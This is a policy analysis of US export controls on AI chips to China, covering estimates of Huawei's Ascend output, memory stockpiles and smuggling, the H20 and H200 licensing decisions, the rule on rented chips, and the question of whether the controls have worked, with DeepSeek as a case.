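Suppose SMIC uses 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies and Huawei can get 2 million memory stacks that year. The wafers yield 1.92 million good dies, enough for 960,000 chips. The memory is enough for only 250,000 chips, of which about 190,000 work after packaging. Doubling the number of wafers would only leave more dies unused, while another million stacks would add about 94,000 chips.

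### Dies from Taiwan and memory from Korea

In 2024 and 2025 Huawei could use dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. The United States had cut it off from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2020, but Huawei placed orders through intermediaries. Government officials told CSIS that it obtained more than 2 million dies this way. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging losses. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number of dies at 2.9 million.

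Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through the Chinese company Sophgo. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules. The analysis firm TechInsights later found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's 910C, as the House Select Committee on China (2025) noted in a letter to the commerce secretary. This supports the account of where the parts came from, but a teardown can't show how many there were.

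Huawei stockpiled memory too. The plan for US controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, giving buyers months of warning, which CSIS compared to "attacking without the surprise". BIS announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a production model from SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, and that China bought 13 million in total. The 7 million alone would be enough for about 650,000 910Cs after packaging losses, the number SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in all of 2025.

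Some memory still reached China afterwards. The rule exempted stacks already packaged with a processor, and Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors shipped non-functional chips with memory attached. They believe this particular trade stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory by dividing the distributors' unusually high revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, a method it calls highly speculative.

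### Why BIS said 200,000

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes the remark as a response to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground.

Most outside figures were much higher. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 chips, which TrendForce, a market research firm, contrasted with the Commerce Department's 200,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report from the autumn that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

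| Source | Date | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, cited by TrendForce | Spring 2025 | more than 800,000 |
| Mizuho, cited by TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 |
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer |
| Huawei's reported target, cited by Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Bloomberg, cited by IEEE ComSoc | Autumn 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs |
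| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 |

The most likely explanation for Kessler's figure is that it left out chips built from TSMC's dies. At the yields CSIS gives, making 200,000 of the 910C chips would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of the 7-nanometre wafers SMIC was then making. That share is plausible because SMIC used most of its capacity for other products.

Such a low figure for SMIC is also consistent with much higher shipments, because Huawei could have used dies from TSMC. The chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei would have needed perhaps 2.6 million, fewer than the 2.9 million it reportedly got from TSMC. It could therefore have shipped 805,000 chips in 2025 with very few dies from SMIC. But Kessler didn't say that the low figure excluded foreign dies, and Patel and colleagues thought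 SMIC was making far more than this.

Officials may also have carried forward an old figure for Kessler's number, since Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024. Confusing dies with chips can add another factor of two, because each 910C chip has two dies. Bloomberg reported Huawei's 2026 plan in both units, as 600,000 910Cs and as up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range.

As a forecast of how many chips Huawei's customers would receive, 200,000 was probably about a quarter of the true number. The 2025 total is still an estimate. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put it at about 800,000, but they use the same count of stockpiled memory, and Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is only about half of theirs.

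### The forecasts for 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected its stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of the year, leaving it dependent on CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, which had barely begun to make high-bandwidth memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

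Erich Grunewald also treated CXMT's memory as the limit. He forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected domestically made Ascends to supply about a quarter of that, equivalent to roughly 200,000 H100s or 260,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is more than four times as high in computing power. The last column of the table converts its chip counts to computing power using the chips' peak speeds.

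| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |
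| Total | 1.5 million | | about 870,000 |

The earlier forecasts were close on the number of chips that Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support, which they had modelled most carefully. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

Patel and colleagues missed the 950PR. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage of running a model where slow memory does the least harm. During prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and would be a poor choice for writing long answers.

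The foreign stockpile also seems to have lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 20% of chips fail in packaging. It then subtracts what Huawei used for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

10.4 million − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.8 million stacks left

2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

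Smuggled memory used in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. The remainder depends heavily on Huawei's share of the memory stacks, which has to be assumed because nobody outside the company knows it. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would fall from 280,000 chips to 150,000.

Part of the 2026 total was still a forecast in September, since Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to over 370 customers (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). They would contain about 384,000 chips if each were a 384-chip CloudMatrix, but Wang did not give their sizes, so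 his figures are less help in checking the total.

Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both statements can be true because US restrictions and Beijing's limits on imports have kept Nvidia's sales down.

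### Plenty of wafers, too little memory

SMIC's capacity has grown quickly. CSIS reported a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres in early 2025 and a target of 50,000 by the end of that year. Its sources attributed the expected growth partly to American equipment that other Chinese factories had bought legally and passed on to SMIC. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below for 2026. If SMIC used all of them for 910Cs, it would make more than 4 million chips a year even at early 2025 yields.

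Huawei has also made its dies easier to manufacture by shrinking them to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. By the yield formula above, a defect rate that spoils 80% of the old dies would spoil about 62% of the new ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about three times as many good dies. However, SMIC makes the 950 with a newer process, which may have a different defect rate.

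CXMT has plenty of wafers too. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a forecast of 350,000 a month by the end of 2026, only 25,000 fewer than the American company Micron. But SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, projects that CXMT will devote just 30,000 of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory by then, up from 5,000 a year earlier. To convert more lines, CXMT needs tools for making vertical connections through the silicon and stacking the layers.

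The estimate of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory depends heavily on when CXMT reaches 30,000. Epoch AI treats this as a year-end rate and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making far fewer. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be nearly a million chips instead of 240,000.

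Epoch AI expects production of 100,000 wafers a month by 2028, enough for Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year without foreign memory. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. The memory shortage would be much less severe by then, but Nvidia would get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times in 2026. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

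There is less evidence on Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. It competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, and the House committee's letter cites a report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon and others expand. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) gives a scenario in which all Chinese designers together ship roughly 9 million AI chips in 2030. The computing power of those chips would depend on their speed, which is not yet known.

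### Does a high estimate make denial pointless?

When White House officials were considering H200 sales in late 2025, they took into account estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that the House committee quotes. If those estimates were right, foreign availability would be a reason to approve the sales.

Three million 910Cs would need 24 million memory stacks, or 32 million with packaging losses, about two and a half times everything China had stockpiled. The three million estimate seems to be based on wafers alone. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, but about 300,000 with the memory they expected it to have. Someone who saw only the first of these figures would have thought China was nearly self-sufficient.

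The high estimate of three million 910Cs, equal to about 2.3 million H100s, was about 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure for 2026. The forecasts based on CXMT's memory were further off, too low by a factor of about four, although Patel and colleagues had explicitly assumed no smuggling.

Denying China chips would still have served a purpose if the estimate of 3 million had been correct. Huawei's output would have been about a tenth of Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers would have wanted more chips. Castellano cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than 6 million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion. These were not orders, but buyers with enough domestic chips would have little reason to express interest.

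High estimates have also supported the opposite argument. CSIS expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two, and concluded that Washington should enforce its controls better. Its forecast was about right for the number of chips. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even at a 20% yield, and blamed continued sales of foreign equipment.

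### Does a low estimate show that denial works?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia even under generous assumptions. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and finds that Huawei would still produce only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in those years. The paper says 800,000 is double the highest public estimate, but the Wall Street Journal had already published that figure. The "very aggressive" assumption for 2025 now looks about right. The conclusion still holds, because even the upper end of Epoch AI's intervals puts Huawei at only 6% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

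To judge what refusing a licence does to China, it makes more sense to compare Huawei's output with what China already has than with Nvidia's worldwide output, which mainly shows who is ahead. An extra 880,000 H100-equivalents would increase the stock inside the country at the end of 2025 by about half, which is a lot for Chinese developers even if it is small beside Nvidia's output. A million H200s would add slightly more than Huawei's whole output for the year, so withholding them does deprive China of substantial computing power in the short term.

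Low production supports restricting finished chips less directly than it supports restricting their parts, because it results partly from the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment. If Washington kept the H200 out of China but let Korean memory in, Huawei could pair that memory with SMIC's spare dies. Chinese negotiators seem to have seen it the same way. In the 2025 trade talks, they asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

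## How were the estimates used in the decisions on the H20, the H200 and rented chips?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, held back a faster chip, allowed sales of the H200, and then restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts had published estimates relevant to most of these decisions, but officials rarely cited them. The reasons officials gave in public were mostly trade talks, revenue and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

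### The H20, restricted in April 2025 and released in July

When Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement in April 2025, the only government reason it gave was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it cited no figures for this. Officials did use technical data, since the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China had already asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the H20.

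Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied with market figures on an earnings call on 28 May. He said that a $50 billion Chinese market was now effectively closed to American companies, and that half of the world's AI researchers worked in China. He also argued on the call that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad. A senator read that remark back to him in December 2026 (transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

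Nvidia used the $50 billion figure to describe lost sales, but anyone worried about China's computing power could also read it as a measure of how much the controls were holding back. By Epoch AI's figures, servers in the Supermicro smuggling case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $50 billion would buy about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one and a half times the total stock inside China at the end of 2025.

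On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If so, Chinese developers badly needed the H20. In July the US government agreed to license it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and that the decision was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

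Diplomacy explains the July decision well, but Kessler's production estimate explains very little of it, because the estimate is consistent with both selling chips and withholding them. If Huawei is weak, the US has a reason to withhold chips, since China can't replace them, but also a reason to sell them, since US companies can capture the market before Huawei grows.

### The 31-to-1 scenario of autumn 2025

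In October 2025, shortly before President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the administration was considering sales of Nvidia's B30A chip to China. The Institute for Progress forecast that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China without exports, but less than four times as much with large B30A sales.

The second ratio depends mostly on how many B30As Nvidia would sell. Let China's new computing power without exports be 1 and America's 31, and let *x* be the computing power of the exported chips. If every exported chip would otherwise have gone to an American buyer, then:

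(31 − x) ÷ (1 + x) = 4, so x ≈ 5.4

If Nvidia made extra chips for China instead, the American figure would stay at 31 and *x* would be about 6.8. So the ratio would fall to four only if Nvidia sold China five to seven times as much computing power as China would gain from every other source. If exports had only doubled China's gain, the ratio would have been about 15 to 1. Chinese demand made sales on the larger scale conceivable, but the fall from 31 to 4 depends on a sales forecast as well as a fact about chips.

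The Council on Foreign Relations answered a different argument for selling. Its estimate that Huawei would make only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia bears on whether China could fill the gap by itself. The Institute for Progress estimate bears on how much computing power American sales would add. Neither estimate measures how much danger a given amount of computing power adds, which officials would need to know to choose a limit between no sales and unlimited sales.

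The administration did not approve the B30A. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had advised the president against it. They may have seen the think tank's ratios, which were circulating in Washington at the time, but they had many other reasons to object. Any influence the ratios had was brief, because the president approved the H200 a month later.

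### The H200 announcement, and then the rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. In its press release of 13 January, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the new licensing rule as a consequence of that announcement, so BIS was working out the terms of a decision the president had already made.

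At least one estimate had reached the White House before then. According to Bloomberg, officials took into account the forecast of "a few million" Huawei 910Cs in 2026. This is the only one of the five decisions for which there is an account of officials considering a particular estimate of Chinese capacity. Going by Epoch AI's later figures, the forecast was far too high.

The forecast is surprising because it was at least ten times the figure for the year before in Kessler's testimony. The government approved sales after each figure came out.

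In public, the administration argued that the sales would bring economic benefits. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Kessler as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the president's announcement promised gains for American manufacturing and taxpayers. The accompanying figure was the government's 25% share.

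The government collects that share through the tariff President Trump signed on 14 January, hours after a House Foreign Affairs hearing on winning the AI race against the Chinese Communist Party (Mayer Brown, 2026). Revenue explains this arrangement better than any estimate of China's computing power does, because a 25% charge doesn't make an H200 less useful for training a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated one measurable aim in the rule's preamble: the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Checking this requires an estimate for each country, and BIS cited none. The aim hardly restricts anything if the public estimates are right. The United States had very roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about eight times as many as there were inside China.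 Another million H200s in China would have cut the ratio to about five.

BIS expected the rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That time would have to cover documenting American sales, customer screening, physical security and laboratory testing.

### The limit on H200 shipments

The rule caps exports of each chip at half of American sales:

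TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to American customers since the chip's launch

If American customers have received 1.8 million H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, the total is 28.5 billion TPP. Half of that is 14.25 billion TPP, or 900,000 H200s.

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the ceiling of 900,000, which implies the 1.8 million figure. Introl also describes 900,000 H200s as twice China's domestic production capacity for 2026, which now looks wrong. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, so the full allowance would roughly equal Huawei's output.

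The cap limits a running total, so it doesn't slow the pace of sales. American purchases since the H200's launch counted toward setting it from the first day, and Nvidia could in principle have applied to ship the whole allowance at once. The cap rises only while Americans keep buying the H200, so it will stop rising once they have all moved to newer chips.

The preamble and the legal text also differ. The preamble compares shipments of a product with American sales "of that product", but the certification that exporters must sign adds up TPP for the "commodities described in the license application", in the plural. If Americans had bought 1.8 million H200s and 2 million H100s (invented figures), counting each model separately would let China receive 900,000 H200s and a million H100s. A seller that put both models in one application could use the certification's wording to argue for a combined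 allowance of 1.9 million chips, all of them H200s. BIS would probably reject this argument, since the certification also refers to "the same" commodities.

BIS applies the cap using the figures for American shipments that sellers report with each application. These figures should be far more accurate than an outside estimate, but they are private, so nobody outside the government and the companies can calculate the cap exactly or check whether a seller has exceeded it.

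Erich Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November 2026 is only 4% of the 900,000 cap. But Reuters reported another 600,000 in Hong Kong, and Morrison Foerster point out that Hong Kong is part of China for the purposes of US export controls. If Nvidia sold those chips under licence, about 640,000 count against the cap, or 71% of it. The shipments would then have complied with the rule only if American customers had received at least 1.28 million H200s.

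Beijing has limited H200 imports more than Washington's cap has. When the new rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. An American estimate of how many H200s Chinese companies wanted could not have predicted how many their government would let in.

### Chips rented abroad

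In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which raised doubts about whether exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that they still needed one, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Existing data centres could keep operating. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the intervening year.

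The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that others owned. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to do that. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or a group of other countries under US arms embargoes.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s

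Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the limit. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order each year without a licence. A cluster of 758 H100s, which is also about at the limit, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. ByteDance's rental of 2,000 B200s in Norway is about six times the limit.

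Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. An operator must count data centres as one if it has networked them to share work, so three linked sites with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit, although each alone would not. The control also applies if an operator imports chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

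The rule has a separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, which exempts qualifying American companies there if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption doesn't cover the limit on renting, so a qualifying American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia for its other customers without a licence but would need one to serve ByteDance on a large scale.

BIS did not visibly use public estimates of rented computing power in the announcement. Its press release gave no figures, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the agency did not quantify the computing involved. BIS may not have needed an estimate, because a limit of 12 million TPP covers nearly all large rentals whichever figure in ChinaTalk's interval is right. To keep the million or so H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's rental estimate below the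 limit, operators would have to spread them over roughly 1,350 unconnected data centres, or about 800 at the bottom of the interval and 2,400 at the top.

The estimates would matter more for judging the rule's cost, which depends on how much business cloud companies lose. They would also help officials decide what to examine next. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A rule on exports and on transfers within foreign countries would not obviously apply to chips that stay in the United States.

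The date of the rule suggests another explanation. Huang resigned on 12 November amid a controversy over his personal relationships and returned on 23 November (Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026)). One of those relationships was with a former executive of Megaspeed. BIS released the rule three days after he resigned, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal.

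The scandal can explain the rule's date better than its content. Officials had been studying Chinese rentals since at least August, and the provisions on linked data centres and changes of use could not have been written in three days. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as "long-awaited". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, which was unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Outside technical evidence usually gets into a chip rule through BIS's staff and technical committees, so it is harder than usual to tell what evidence the drafters used.

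### What Congress did with the numbers

Lawmakers have quoted outside research on chips more openly than BIS has. The House Select Committee on China's 2025 letter to Lutnick drew on TechInsights' teardown of the 910C, the Bloomberg report about Huawei's output and a report on how Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity. The committee used these mainly to argue that Huawei could not replace Nvidia.

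Two bills would go further than the rules. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips. CNAS published its estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips a month later, so the estimate can't have prompted the bill, but its supporters could cite it.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly control the use of chips over a network, whereas the November rule does so indirectly by regulating where the chips may go. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Act by 369 votes to 22. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. The November rule has made the Act less urgent but not redundant, because control over access could also cover data centres inside the United States.

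Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when the chair, Tim Scott, asked about smuggling, Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Eighteen months earlier, he had said that he knew of no evidence of diversion. His reply settled that smuggling happens, which the estimates had long made hard to doubt, but he gave no indication of its scale.

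Huang (2026) gives no market figures in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, though he had given some in his earnings call of May 2025. He instead sets out the principles that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The H200 cap fits the second principle, since it lets China have at most half as many H200s as America. Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had developed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

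At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned Huang about who owned Megaspeed, how he had met its former executive and what he had known about her. This focus is understandable, because a witness can answer for his own conduct but can dismiss a 90% interval as somebody else's guess. As a result, one company's 50,000 missing chips have had more political effect than the estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in total.

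### How strong is the evidence of influence?

The best evidence that a public number influenced a decision is a citation in the rule, as when BIS named the Top500 list in its reasons for a new computer threshold in 2006. A lawmaker's citation shows that a number entered the debate, but lawmakers often look for figures to support a position they already hold. An official's account of the deliberations can reveal more, though it usually comes anonymously and from someone with an interest in how the decision looks. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, because think tanks publish when a decision is near, and some of them will have favored the outcome whether or not they influenced it.

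| Decision | Public number in circulation | Evidence that it mattered | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | The chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth | Strong: the letter to Nvidia uses both measures | Supercomputer risk, pressure from Congress |
| H20 released, July 2025 | Kessler's 200,000 Huawei chips | None | Trade deal |
| B30A withheld, autumn 2025 | 31-to-1 and 4-to-1 ratios | Timing only | Senior advisers' objections |
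| H200 released, December 2025 | "A few million" Huawei chips in 2026 | Moderate: press account of officials' reasoning | President's deal for a 25% share |
| Rentals restricted, November 2026 | About a million rented H100-equivalents | Timing only | Long preparation, then the Nvidia scandal |

The evidence that public data influenced decisions is strongest for a chip's specifications, which officials could read off a data sheet. It is much weaker for estimates of stocks, smuggling and production. Of these, the forecast of Huawei's output comes closest to having a documented effect, but it overstated China's capacity and supported a decision that the president also had commercial reasons to make.

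Officials may still have relied on published estimates without citing them. Few have had to say under oath whether they did. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was commerce secretary for all five decisions, and senators could ask him which figures the department had when it made them.

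## Have the controls worked?

Analysts who disagree about whether the chip controls have worked are often measuring different things. An analyst may conclude that the controls have failed because Chinese users have obtained plenty of Nvidia's fastest chips through smuggling or rental, or that they have worked because the United States has about eight times as much AI computing power as China. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, many people judged the controls by a third measure, the quality of Chinese models.

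Three other measures of success get less attention: how much the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies, how fast China's own chip industry has grown, and what has happened to the military uses that BIS named first in 2022. Public data covers the six measures very unevenly. Model quality is the easiest to measure because anyone can download and test a Chinese model with public weights. Estimates of chip holdings and production are very uncertain. Evidence of harm to companies comes mostly from interviews and anonymous remarks, and there is hardly any evidence on the military effect.

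### Compared with what?

Even perfect measurements could not show how China would have done without the controls. CSIS makes this point in response to people who cite Chinese successes as proof that the controls failed. It writes that before October 2022, leading Chinese companies already produced more AI patents than American companies, published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres. CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would be ahead by now without the controls.

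Jensen Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia had lost at $50 billion, or about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By a crude estimate, one year of such sales would have raised the stock of chips inside China at the end of 2025 from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 4.6 million. CSIS notes that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so most of these chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers. The American lead would then have been less than 3 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. This estimate probably overstates the controls' effect, because Huang had reason to make the lost market sound large, and Chinese companies with legal access would have bought fewer smuggled and domestic chips.

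In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, gave a reason to doubt that the controls explain the whole gap in computing power between China and the United States. He pointed out that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd if China was short of them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had also not raised their investment as steadily as Google and Microsoft. They may have feared that a chatbot would say something about Xi Jinping, doubted that customers would pay, or remembered the regulatory crackdown a few years earlier. If so, China would have had less computing power than the United States in 2023 and 2024 even with free trade. The argument is weaker for 2026, when Chinese customers reportedly expressed interest in more than 6 million Nvidia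 chips.

### DeepSeek and its 2,048 chips

DeepSeek is a laboratory owned by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, wiped more than $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day. What alarmed investors was the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1. DeepSeek's technical report gives a cluster of 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

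2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

These numbers are believable, though some commentators called them propaganda. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. To perform that many in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at about 34% of their 16-bit peak, a lower share than Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3. It excludes earlier experiments, the work that turned V3 into R1, the cost of serving users and the purchase of the chips. CSIS stresses that DeepSeek said clearly what the figure covered, so the misunderstanding was the readers' fault.

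DeepSeek's total holdings are more disputed. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put them at 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, with $1.63 billion spent on servers. By peak speed, these 60,000 chips equal about 28,000 H100s, because the H20 is much slower than the H100. Together they could have done V3's final training in about four days.

The dispute matters for the controls mainly because of the 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China. DeepSeek says it used H800s, and it would have had good reason to hide anything else. But the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's design features make sense only for chips with slow links. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek trained on H800s, but not as proof that it had no better chips. Chinese media have claimed that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s.

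### What DeepSeek says about the controls

One reading is that the controls failed because good models no longer need many advanced chips. Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie had made a similar case before R1, in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). They pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which used H20 chips that Nvidia could then legally sell to China, as evidence that better software was eroding the advantage the controls were meant to protect. The law professor Angela Zhang went further, arguing that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to become more efficient.

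The simplest reply is that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so V3 tested the flawed 2022 rule and not its replacement. The flaw was worse than it looked from outside. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and Nvidia to need years to design anything better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could slow a finished A100's links to other chips by blowing tiny fuses, which it builds into chips to work around manufacturing defects. Former officials said the government understood by December 2022 that its policy would not work as intended, but did not change it for another ten months. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, including chips with little use in AI.

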